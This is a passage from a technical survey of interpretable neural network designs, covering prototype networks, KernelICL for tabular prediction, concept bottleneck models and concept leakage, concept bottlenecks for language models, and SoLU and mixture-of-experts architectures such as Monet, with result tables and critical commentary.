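They traced part of the problem to how ProtoPNet's training separates species. It discourages a chipping sparrow prototype from matching a field sparrow, even though the two birds have almost the same wing. In their repaired network, each prototype affects only the score of its own species. They also added a penalty that makes the deeper layers preserve the spatial layout of the earlier ones. Without it, a cell deep in the network may describe a different part of the image from the one it appears to cover.

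With a ResNet-34 backbone, these repairs and a revised training recipe raised the share of consistent prototypes from 15 to 71 percent and accuracy from 79.2 to 84.0 percent. The ordinary network scored 82.3 percent, but Chen and colleagues had published the same figure, so the newer recipe may account for some of the prototype network's advantage.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) does not learn prototypes at all. It assigns five output channels to each class before training. At every position in the image, all the channels share a fixed total of activation, and each channel then keeps only its highest value across positions. The network predicts the class whose five channels come closest to being equally active while all others are inactive. Training takes a single stage and needs only the ordinary task loss.

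OPAL matched or beat its own backbone in 39 of 45 tests, and its largest loss was one point. Some of the gains look too large to come from the method alone. On cars, for example, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 71.9 percent, compared with 84.3 percent with OPAL, which suggests that the shared training settings suited the ordinary network poorly. On ImageNet, a much broader task, OPAL scored 76.1 percent and its backbone scored 76.7 percent.

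The table compares these networks' results on birds with those of PIP-Net (2023) and LucidPPN (2025), two other successors of ProtoPNet. The last column gives the difference from an ordinary network with the same backbone (ResNet-152 in the first two rows and ConvNeXt-Tiny in the others).

| Network | Consistent prototypes | Stability | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% | −3.5 |
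| Huang and colleagues | 62.1% | 70.8% | +3.6 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% | +0.1 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% | −2.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% | +1.4 |

The newer networks lose little accuracy on this dataset, but none of them is best on every measure, and half of OPAL's prototypes still move between body parts. OPAL also drops the projection onto training patches. It shows where each channel responded and lets the user compare images, but it classifies an image without comparing it to a stored example.

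*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) questions whether prototypes need special training. It extracts them from an ordinary trained network. On four backbones, these prototypes were 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points more consistent than those of earlier prototype networks. Carretero and colleagues reply that such a method can only explain features the network has already learned, whereas training can improve the features themselves. *ProtoQuant* (2026) keeps the pretrained backbone and trains only the prototypes on top. It classified birds more accurately than PIP-Net, which reached 84.3 percent.

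A prototype that always activates on the head can still respond to something other than what a person notices there, so a network can score well on consistency without being understandable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that a single ProtoPNet prototype often mixes several concepts, and that removing uninformative prototypes helped less than Chen and colleagues had reported. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) trained networks on broad categories such as "tree" while withholding finer labels such as "pine" and "oak". The prototypes ProtoPNet chose for an image shared its finer label only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. This is a hard test for ProtoPNet, because its training gave it no reason to distinguish pines from oaks.

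ProtoPNet also shows only the few prototypes with the highest similarity, which can leave out weaker matches needed to justify the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives an example of this and proposes explanations with a formal guarantee. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends these explanations to other prototype designs.

### Predicting from whole training examples

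With data in tables, such as medical records, a network can compare a new case with whole past cases. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) do this in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. Their method, KernelICL, modifies TabICL, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row without being retrained. KernelICL replaces the final layers with a weighted average:

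ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, either 0 or 1, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Examples closer to the new case x in the network's internal space get more weight. If past patients who had a disease account for 80 percent of the weight, the predicted probability of disease is 80 percent.

Nobody can check a prediction that averages over thousands of patients, so Miftachov and colleagues measure perplexity, exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on example i. Perplexity is the effective number of examples contributing to a prediction. Five examples with equal weights give a perplexity of 5. Dividing perplexity by the size of the training set gives the share of examples that a person would have to inspect. The table shows averages over 55 datasets.

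| Final layer | Accuracy | Share of examples to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers, same fine-tuning | 82.91% | not applicable |
| Weights that fall smoothly with distance | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

Writing the prediction as a weighted average of training examples barely reduced accuracy, but that alone did not make it readable, because 28.6 percent of 10,000 training examples is still 2,860 cases. Cutting the number to five lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the ordinary layers, which left KernelICL about level with CatBoost, at 81.47 percent.

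On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL with five neighbours correctly classified 116 of 154 test patients, while a standard nearest-neighbour method that compares the raw measurements correctly classified 106. KernelICL's neighbours were also closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two main risk factors, but further away in insulin level and skin thickness.

The five neighbours do not show a doctor why the network placed them close to the patient. TabICL's layers process the training labels before KernelICL measures any distance, so they could first predict the likely diagnosis and then place the patient near others who share it. In that case, the neighbours would illustrate the prediction without being the reason for it.

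## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through human-named concepts

A prototype network shows users similar examples but leaves them to work out what the examples have in common. A concept bottleneck model names the properties it relies on. To grade arthritis in a knee X-ray, it first estimates things a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those estimates alone. Researchers were building such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested whether such models were still less accurate when built with modern networks.

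### From input to concepts to label

The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept, and a label predictor f turns those numbers into an answer:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The k concept values are called a bottleneck because the input can influence the answer only through them. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k neurons and training each neuron to match one concept. This requires training examples that people have labeled with the concepts as well as the answer. Once trained, the model estimates the concepts itself.

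A person who disagrees with one of the estimates can change it. In this invented example, concept values run from 0 to 3 and the label predictor is a simple formula:

severity = 0.1 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the model estimates narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2, so the predicted severity is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.6. Researchers call this correction a concept intervention. It shows how the model's prediction depends on its estimate of bone spurs, not what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed one.

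### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent training** teaches g to predict the concepts that people marked and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from those same marks.
- **Sequential training** teaches g first and then trains f on g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to minimise task loss + λ · Σⱼ (loss on concept j).

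Joint training combines a constraint built into the architecture, the bottleneck, with an interpretability penalty, the concept loss, which is weighted by λ. A λ close to zero gives an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Knee X-rays and birds

The knee data were 36,369 X-rays with ten concepts, and the models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird data covered the 200 species used to test ProtoPNet, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee column below gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the true grade that weights large errors more heavily.

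| Model | Knee grade: error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

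Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network after training. Their best linear readout got 9.3 percent of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3 percent for the bottleneck models. This result supports training with concepts rather than looking for them afterwards, at least when the developer knows in advance which concepts matter.

To simulate corrections by an expert who never makes mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's concept estimates with the values recorded in the dataset. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but it did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. One jointly trained knee model, with λ at only 0.01, became slightly less accurate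 when the researchers corrected its concepts.

Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on birds, though only when they covered several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned the bird data by majority vote. If most crows in the dataset had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. The "expert" therefore supplied the standard traits of each species, and a full set of those traits nearly identifies the species.

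On birds, the bottleneck had a clear advantage when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2 percent. Many species share each concept, so during training a concept appeared against many backgrounds and was harder to confuse with any one of them.

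### When a bottleneck must cost accuracy

A concept bottleneck model has to lose accuracy if the label depends on something the concepts leave out. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small artificial task. Three independent facts are each true half the time, and the answer is yes if at least two are true. A model given all three facts can always be right. With only two, it can still be right whenever they agree, but it has to guess when they differ, which happens half the time. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75 percent, however large the model is.

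The loss in accuracy is unavoidable when the input X still provides information about the label Y once you know the concepts C, written I(Y; X | C) > 0 in information theory. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this is normal outside benchmarks, because annotating concepts is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

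If the concepts are complete, there need be no loss. Radiologists assign the knee grade by looking at the concepts Koh and colleagues used, which probably explains why that bottleneck did so well. Their paper also analyses a simple case in which concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With plenty of training data,

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

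Here d is the number of input features, k is the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the label and the concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With 100 features, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2/1.1, so the bottleneck model has at most about 18 percent of the ordinary model's excess error. The concepts help because they are less noisy than the label and fewer than the input features.

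### Concept leakage

Some bottleneck models are more accurate than their concepts should allow. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. The model was right 69 percent of the time instead of the expected 50 percent.

This happens because the concept predictor outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The number depends on how far the image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies with the digit's shape. A 9, for example, may score slightly higher than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. The label predictor can learn from these small differences. Concept leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

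The digit model leaked even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained its concept predictor without using odd and even labels. Joint training makes leakage more likely because it adjusts the concept predictor to lower the task loss, including by passing on information beyond the concepts. Suppose two equally common species have identical concepts. A label predictor that receives only yes or no can't distinguish them, so its task loss is at best ln 2, or 0.69. The concept predictor could instead output 0.9 for "black wings" on one species and 0.7 on the other. Both values still mean yes, but the average loss on that concept is 0.13 higher than if both outputs were 0.9. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the penalty is about 0.001, while the task loss can fall by almost 0.69. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same setting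 and acknowledged that its results depended heavily on λ.

Mahinpei and colleagues saw this in the task with three facts. A label predictor given the true values of two facts reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with those two facts as its concepts reached 0.999, and each of its concept neurons partly predicted the missing third fact.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts, and finds that leakage about other concepts is usually less damaging. Leakage about the label can make corrections useless. If a concept value of 0.7 encodes the species, a person who corrects it to 1 erases that information. On one dataset in *Chat-CBM* (2025), a standard bottleneck was highly accurate, but correcting its concepts did not help.

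An obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor, but this doesn't always work. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried it on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, and accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe a digit quite well.

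The bird benchmark also trains models to predict features that are not visible in the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers to identify species from the features annotators had marked in each photograph, instead of the majority vote for the species. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds, while published bottleneck models often exceed 70 percent. The figure is not a strict limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and annotators made mistakes. But the species-level concepts used for training disagreed with the marks on individual photographs about 18 percent of the time. Often the feature was out of sight, and a model can predict a hidden leg colour, for example, only by recognising the species from something else.

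When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept predictor to a small patch of the image, the accuracy with which they could predict species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head. Models therefore seem to get much of their accuracy on this benchmark by recognising the species first and then filling in its usual concepts. *Clarity* (2026) likewise reports that bottleneck models can stay accurate while relying on the wrong concepts.

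Other models take their concept scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a written description, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled those scores to test whether the concepts' meanings affected the predictions. An established model of this type still scored above chance, which indicates strong leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in the same paper's tests.

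### Richer concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room. For every image, their network produces two lists of numbers per concept, ĉ⁺ for the case where the concept is present and ĉ⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

ĉ = p · ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) · ĉ⁻

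Suppose ĉ⁺ is (2, 0), ĉ⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1. The label predictor receives (0.2, 0.9). If a person says the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 0). During training, the program makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so the label predictor learns to respond to them.

On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, these networks were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than plain bottlenecks. On celebrity photographs, with six concepts and 256 classes, they beat a network trained without concepts by about five points. Correcting their predicted concepts also improved their accuracy.

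The drawback is that p no longer determines what the label predictor receives. Two birds can both have p = 1 for "white wings" but pass on different lists, because ĉ⁺ depends on the whole image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that birds of the same species had similar lists for this concept, and took this as a sign that the network had learned meaningful detail. The similarity also means that the "white wings" variable carries information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues confirmed that the concept probabilities are not enough to reconstruct these models' predictions. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score barely changed.

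### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Few datasets come with concepts marked. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the bottleneck after training, using concepts learned from other data. For "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and find the direction in the trained network's internal space that best separates them. An image's score for stripes is its position along that direction. A linear model then predicts the label from the image's scores for all the concepts. If the network is CLIP, written descriptions can replace the example images.

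This method falls between active and passive interpretation because it leaves most of the trained network unchanged but replaces the final step. The new model's predictions and mistakes can therefore differ from the original's. The last column of the table is for the version with a residual channel, a path alongside the named concepts that carries information they miss.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
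|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Malignant skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The accuracy lost depends on how well the concepts fit the task. Eight medical concepts were nearly enough for the first set of skin lesions, but using 170 general ones, such as "dog", "snow" and "blurriness", lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points. Replacing those 170 with 527 written descriptions raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52 to 60 percent. Because concept scores are continuous numbers, they can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, so a high AUC does not by itself show that the eight medical concepts explain the diagnosis.

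### The residual channel

On CIFAR-100, the residual channel recovered 16 of the 18 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept part and freeze it, then train the residual r on the original network's internal representation h(x) to make up the difference:

ŷ = f(concepts) + r(h(x))

They found that the residual mostly changed predictions the concept part had got wrong. Users can still see what the concepts contributed to a prediction, but not why the residual changed it.

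The residual can also make corrections ineffective. Suppose the concepts give 2 points to a crow and 1 to a raven, and the residual adds 3 to the raven, which wins by 4 to 2. If a user corrects a concept and this adds 1 point to the crow, the raven still wins by 4 to 3. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding a residual slightly improved performance but did not make corrections more effective. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2022 in models that put unnamed neurons next to the concept neurons and trained everything together. The models were accurate, but corrections had little effect. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a side channel might duplicate the concepts.

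Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper proposes a fix. It adds a term to the training loss:

λ_int · (task loss when every concept is set to its true value)

The extra training term rewards the network for using true concept values when it is given them, and leaves the unnamed neurons to supply the information those concepts lack. In a bird identification task with only 22 concepts, a model with this term and 500 unnamed neurons identified the species correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck. Its concept estimates were almost as accurate as the bottleneck's, and correcting them improved its species predictions.

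Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that when the concepts are incomplete, a bottleneck without leakage explains its predictions no better than one with it. As evidence, the paper compares the five largest weights behind each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. But this comparison ignores the combined effect of the smaller weights, which could be large with 500 unnamed neurons. The additional 26 points of accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts do not contain, and a user cannot tell what it is. That may be acceptable to a birdwatcher, but it is a more serious drawback for a hospital that needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on which scanner took the image. The paper accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats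 them as a problem of neural networks in general. Barbiero and colleagues have since proposed conditions under which a residual leaves the concept part interpretable.

### Using a bottleneck to correct an ordinary network

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept bottleneck temporarily, to correct an ordinary image classifier. The method finds classes that the classifier often confuses and trains a small concept model to imitate the classifier on those classes. It then removes the concepts that contribute most to wrong answers and trains the classifier to copy the edited model. The table compares accuracy with the same backbone.

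| Model | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.28% | 62.41% | 64.63% |
| Concept bottleneck | 92.57% | 54.53% | 56.31% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 93.58% | 58.20% | 64.45% |
| Ordinary network after correction | 95.36% | 62.67% | 64.94% |
| Same method, random concepts removed | 94.72% | 62.51% | 64.75% |

The corrected network was the most accurate on all three datasets, but it gained only about 0.3 points on birds and aircraft. Removing random concepts produced roughly 40 percent of the improvement, so that share had little to do with finding the harmful ones. The final network also has no bottleneck, so users can see which concepts the method removed, but the network's later predictions are as hard to interpret as before.

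### Concept bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For text classification, they asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A separate model scored how closely each training text matched each concept. They then trained a bottleneck of 208 to 476 concepts on top of RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, followed by a linear layer that predicts the class.

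| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Bottleneck, raw scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The last column shows almost no loss of accuracy, but Sun and colleagues used each training text's class label to correct its concept scores, setting the scores of all concepts from other classes to zero. If a positive review complained about prices, for example, its score for "overpriced" became zero. This correction trains the concept neurons to indicate the class as well as the concept, which is a form of leakage built into the training data.

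Human raters scored the match between the concept neurons and the texts that activated them most at 4.12 out of 5 on average, so the neurons do respond to relevant texts. Another experiment suggests they also respond to other things. When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" neuron, 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of these reviews as complaining about prices. The other 21 percent may be that model's errors, or cases where the neuron was just detecting a negative review.

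Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a layer of concept neurons and a parallel layer of unnamed ones. To stop the unnamed neurons from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail. Koh and colleagues had suggested this kind of adversarial training for side channels. Steerling-8B, another language model with 8 billion parameters, also has a concept bottleneck.

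The researchers tested control by turning up one concept neuron, such as "sport", and checking whether the model then wrote about sport. They measured fluency by perplexity, meaning how improbable the generated text is under the original Llama3-8B, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Steering success | Without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
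| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training clearly made the concept neurons more useful for steering. However, perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews and rose by more than a third on film reviews and news. Sun and colleagues still describe the two models as similarly fluent, since broken sentences can push perplexity to around 500. The test also doesn't measure how well the models predict human-written text, which is the usual way to evaluate a language model, so it remains unclear how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

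The concepts in these generation tests were the datasets' class labels, from two for film reviews to 14 for DBpedia. The "sport" neuron can show that the model is writing about sport, but the grammar, the facts and most of the word choice come from the unnamed neurons.

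## SoLU and sparse experts: language models with few active neurons

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed to write text. An alternative is to leave the concepts unnamed and design the model so that each neuron learns to respond to a single concept. Researchers then find out what a neuron responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. These designs usually let only a few neurons be strongly active at a time.

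Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and feedforward layers process the information at each word separately. Researchers have concentrated on changing the feedforward layers because they hold most of a large model's weights and many of their neurons are polysemantic.

### The softmax linear unit

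In an ordinary transformer, each feedforward neuron computes its activation from its own input alone, usually with GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU with a function that makes the neurons compete. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

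The shares are positive and add up to 1, and the largest inputs get much larger shares than the rest. If four neurons have inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or 0.948, because e⁴ is 54.6 and e⁰ is 1. Its activation is 4 × 0.948 = 3.79, and the others stay at zero. With inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 0.25, so every activation falls to 0.25. With (4, 1, 4, 1), the large inputs shrink to 1.9 and the small ones to 0.02.

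SoLU therefore weakens features that are spread over several neurons. Suppose the input (4, 0, 0, 0) represents a feature with its own neuron, and (2, 2, 2, 2) represents an equally strong feature spread over four neurons. Both inputs have length 4, because the squares of their entries add up to 16. SoLU reduces the length of the first only slightly, to 3.79, but turns the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

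### What normalisation recovered, and what it may have hidden

On its own, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. The loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues had expected some loss, because a network that cannot use superposition can represent fewer features.

Adding layer normalisation after SoLU recovered the lost performance. This step subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron's activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. With normalisation, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The task loss, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, usually differed by no more than 0.01, and training slowed by less than 1 percent. The complete method therefore did not measurably reduce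 accuracy at equal size and almost equal compute.

Normalisation can also undo what SoLU does. The table shows how both steps affect two features. One has its own neuron, and the other is weaker and spread over two neurons.

| Step | Feature on one neuron | Weaker feature on two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

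After SoLU, the largest activation on the left is ten times the largest on the right. After normalisation, it is less than twice as large. Elhage and colleagues studied the activations before normalisation, where the spread-out feature is faint, but the rest of the network receives the normalised values, where the feature is strong again. They concluded that the network may preserve superposition in small activations. Features represented this way could be even harder to find than in an ordinary model.

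Elhage and colleagues checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. The sorting was not blinded, so the result is only suggestive, but it is what hidden features would produce. Performance also returned once the network could use superposition again, which they took as circumstantial evidence that superposition is the reason neurons are polysemantic. But normalisation can also make training easier for other reasons, so restoring superposition may not fully explain the recovery.

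### The blinded rating

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes.

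In models with 1 to 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues judged about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they also consider it possible that SoLU works less well at that size.

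Some of the benefit came from normalisation. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

The test also favours SoLU because it covers only strong activations. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, and SoLU shrinks weak activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test, particularly for judging methods that try to make neurons respond to one concept when strongly active.

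SoLU still helped the researchers find things they had missed in ordinary models, especially in the earliest layers. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They also found a neuron for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a one-layer model, where researchers can calculate a neuron's direct effect on the output from its weights. This neuron made random-looking mixtures of capital and small letters more likely and common English words less likely, as expected if it represents base64.

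Elhage and colleagues had expected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. Anthropic, the AI company where they did this work, soon put more effort into dealing with it after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to an already trained one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. Interpretability researchers then increasingly used sparse autoencoders instead of redesigning the network.

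### Dividing a layer into experts

A few groups continued with redesign, using an architecture that developers had adopted to save computing power. A mixture-of-experts model divides a feedforward layer into smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or word fragment), a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ · fⱼ(x)

Here fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and ωⱼ is its router weight, which is zero for unselected experts.

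Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are zero. One of their models has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons in total. It runs two experts per token, so at least 12,288 neurons are zero on any token. An ordinary layer that does about the same amount of arithmetic has 4,096 neurons.

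They expect both width and sparsity to reduce superposition. A wider layer has more neurons, so fewer features have to share one. Sparsity discourages the network from spreading a feature over several neurons. Suppose ten features are present and only ten neurons may be active. If each feature uses one neuron, all ten fit, but if each uses three separate neurons, only three do. Sparsity alone does not stop a neuron from responding to two features that never occur together, such as Korean text and web addresses, because the neuron represents only one of them at a time. Only extra width removes the need for this sharing.

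This design also complicates size comparisons, because the model uses only some of its weights on each token. Its total parameters (all its weights) determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters (the weights it uses on one token) largely determine how much arithmetic it does.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024) reasoned that when a model has only a few experts, each has to cover many unrelated subjects. They therefore gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory. PEER, an earlier design whose experts have one neuron each, needs 4.3 billion weights per layer for a million experts at a typical width.

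Monet instead stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and makes an expert from every possible pair, since 512 × 512 = 262,144. The expert that joins lower half i to upper half j computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the lower half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the upper half, and σ is the activation function. The router scores lower and upper halves separately and keeps the best few of each. If lower half 32 has a share of 0.6 and upper half 49 has a share of 0.5, expert (32, 49) gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is the horizontal version. A vertical version cuts each expert into left and right halves instead.

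Training adds two penalties to the task loss. One encourages the router to use all the experts evenly. The other is the average of 1 minus the highest share the router gives to any expert half, which is 0.1 for a share of 0.9 and 0.6 for a share of 0.4. This pushes the router to give one half a large share, which Park and colleagues expected to make the experts' roles more distinct.

They compared Monet with ordinary Llama-style models, training each on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt.

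| Total parameters (ordinary / Monet) | Ordinary | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 / 0.85 billion | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The better version of Monet was 0.6 to 1.0 points less accurate than ordinary models with slightly fewer parameters. When each question included five worked examples, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points. Small gaps like these can correspond to large differences in model size, because scores rise slowly as models grow. The ordinary models gained only 3.6 points by growing from 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters. At that rate, the largest Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, performs about as well as an ordinary model with 2.9 billion, roughly 30 percent fewer. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two ordinary models and an average of noisy tests.

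Total parameters are a reasonable basis for this comparison because Monet does not save the arithmetic that mixture-of-experts models usually save. Graphics processors are inefficient at picking out different experts for every token, so Monet computes all the halves and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, which leaves few experts contributing to each output.

### What Monet's experts respond to

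Park and colleagues give examples to support their claim that the experts are monosemantic. One expert responds to the names of US states, and another responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" but apparently not in "Bay Area".

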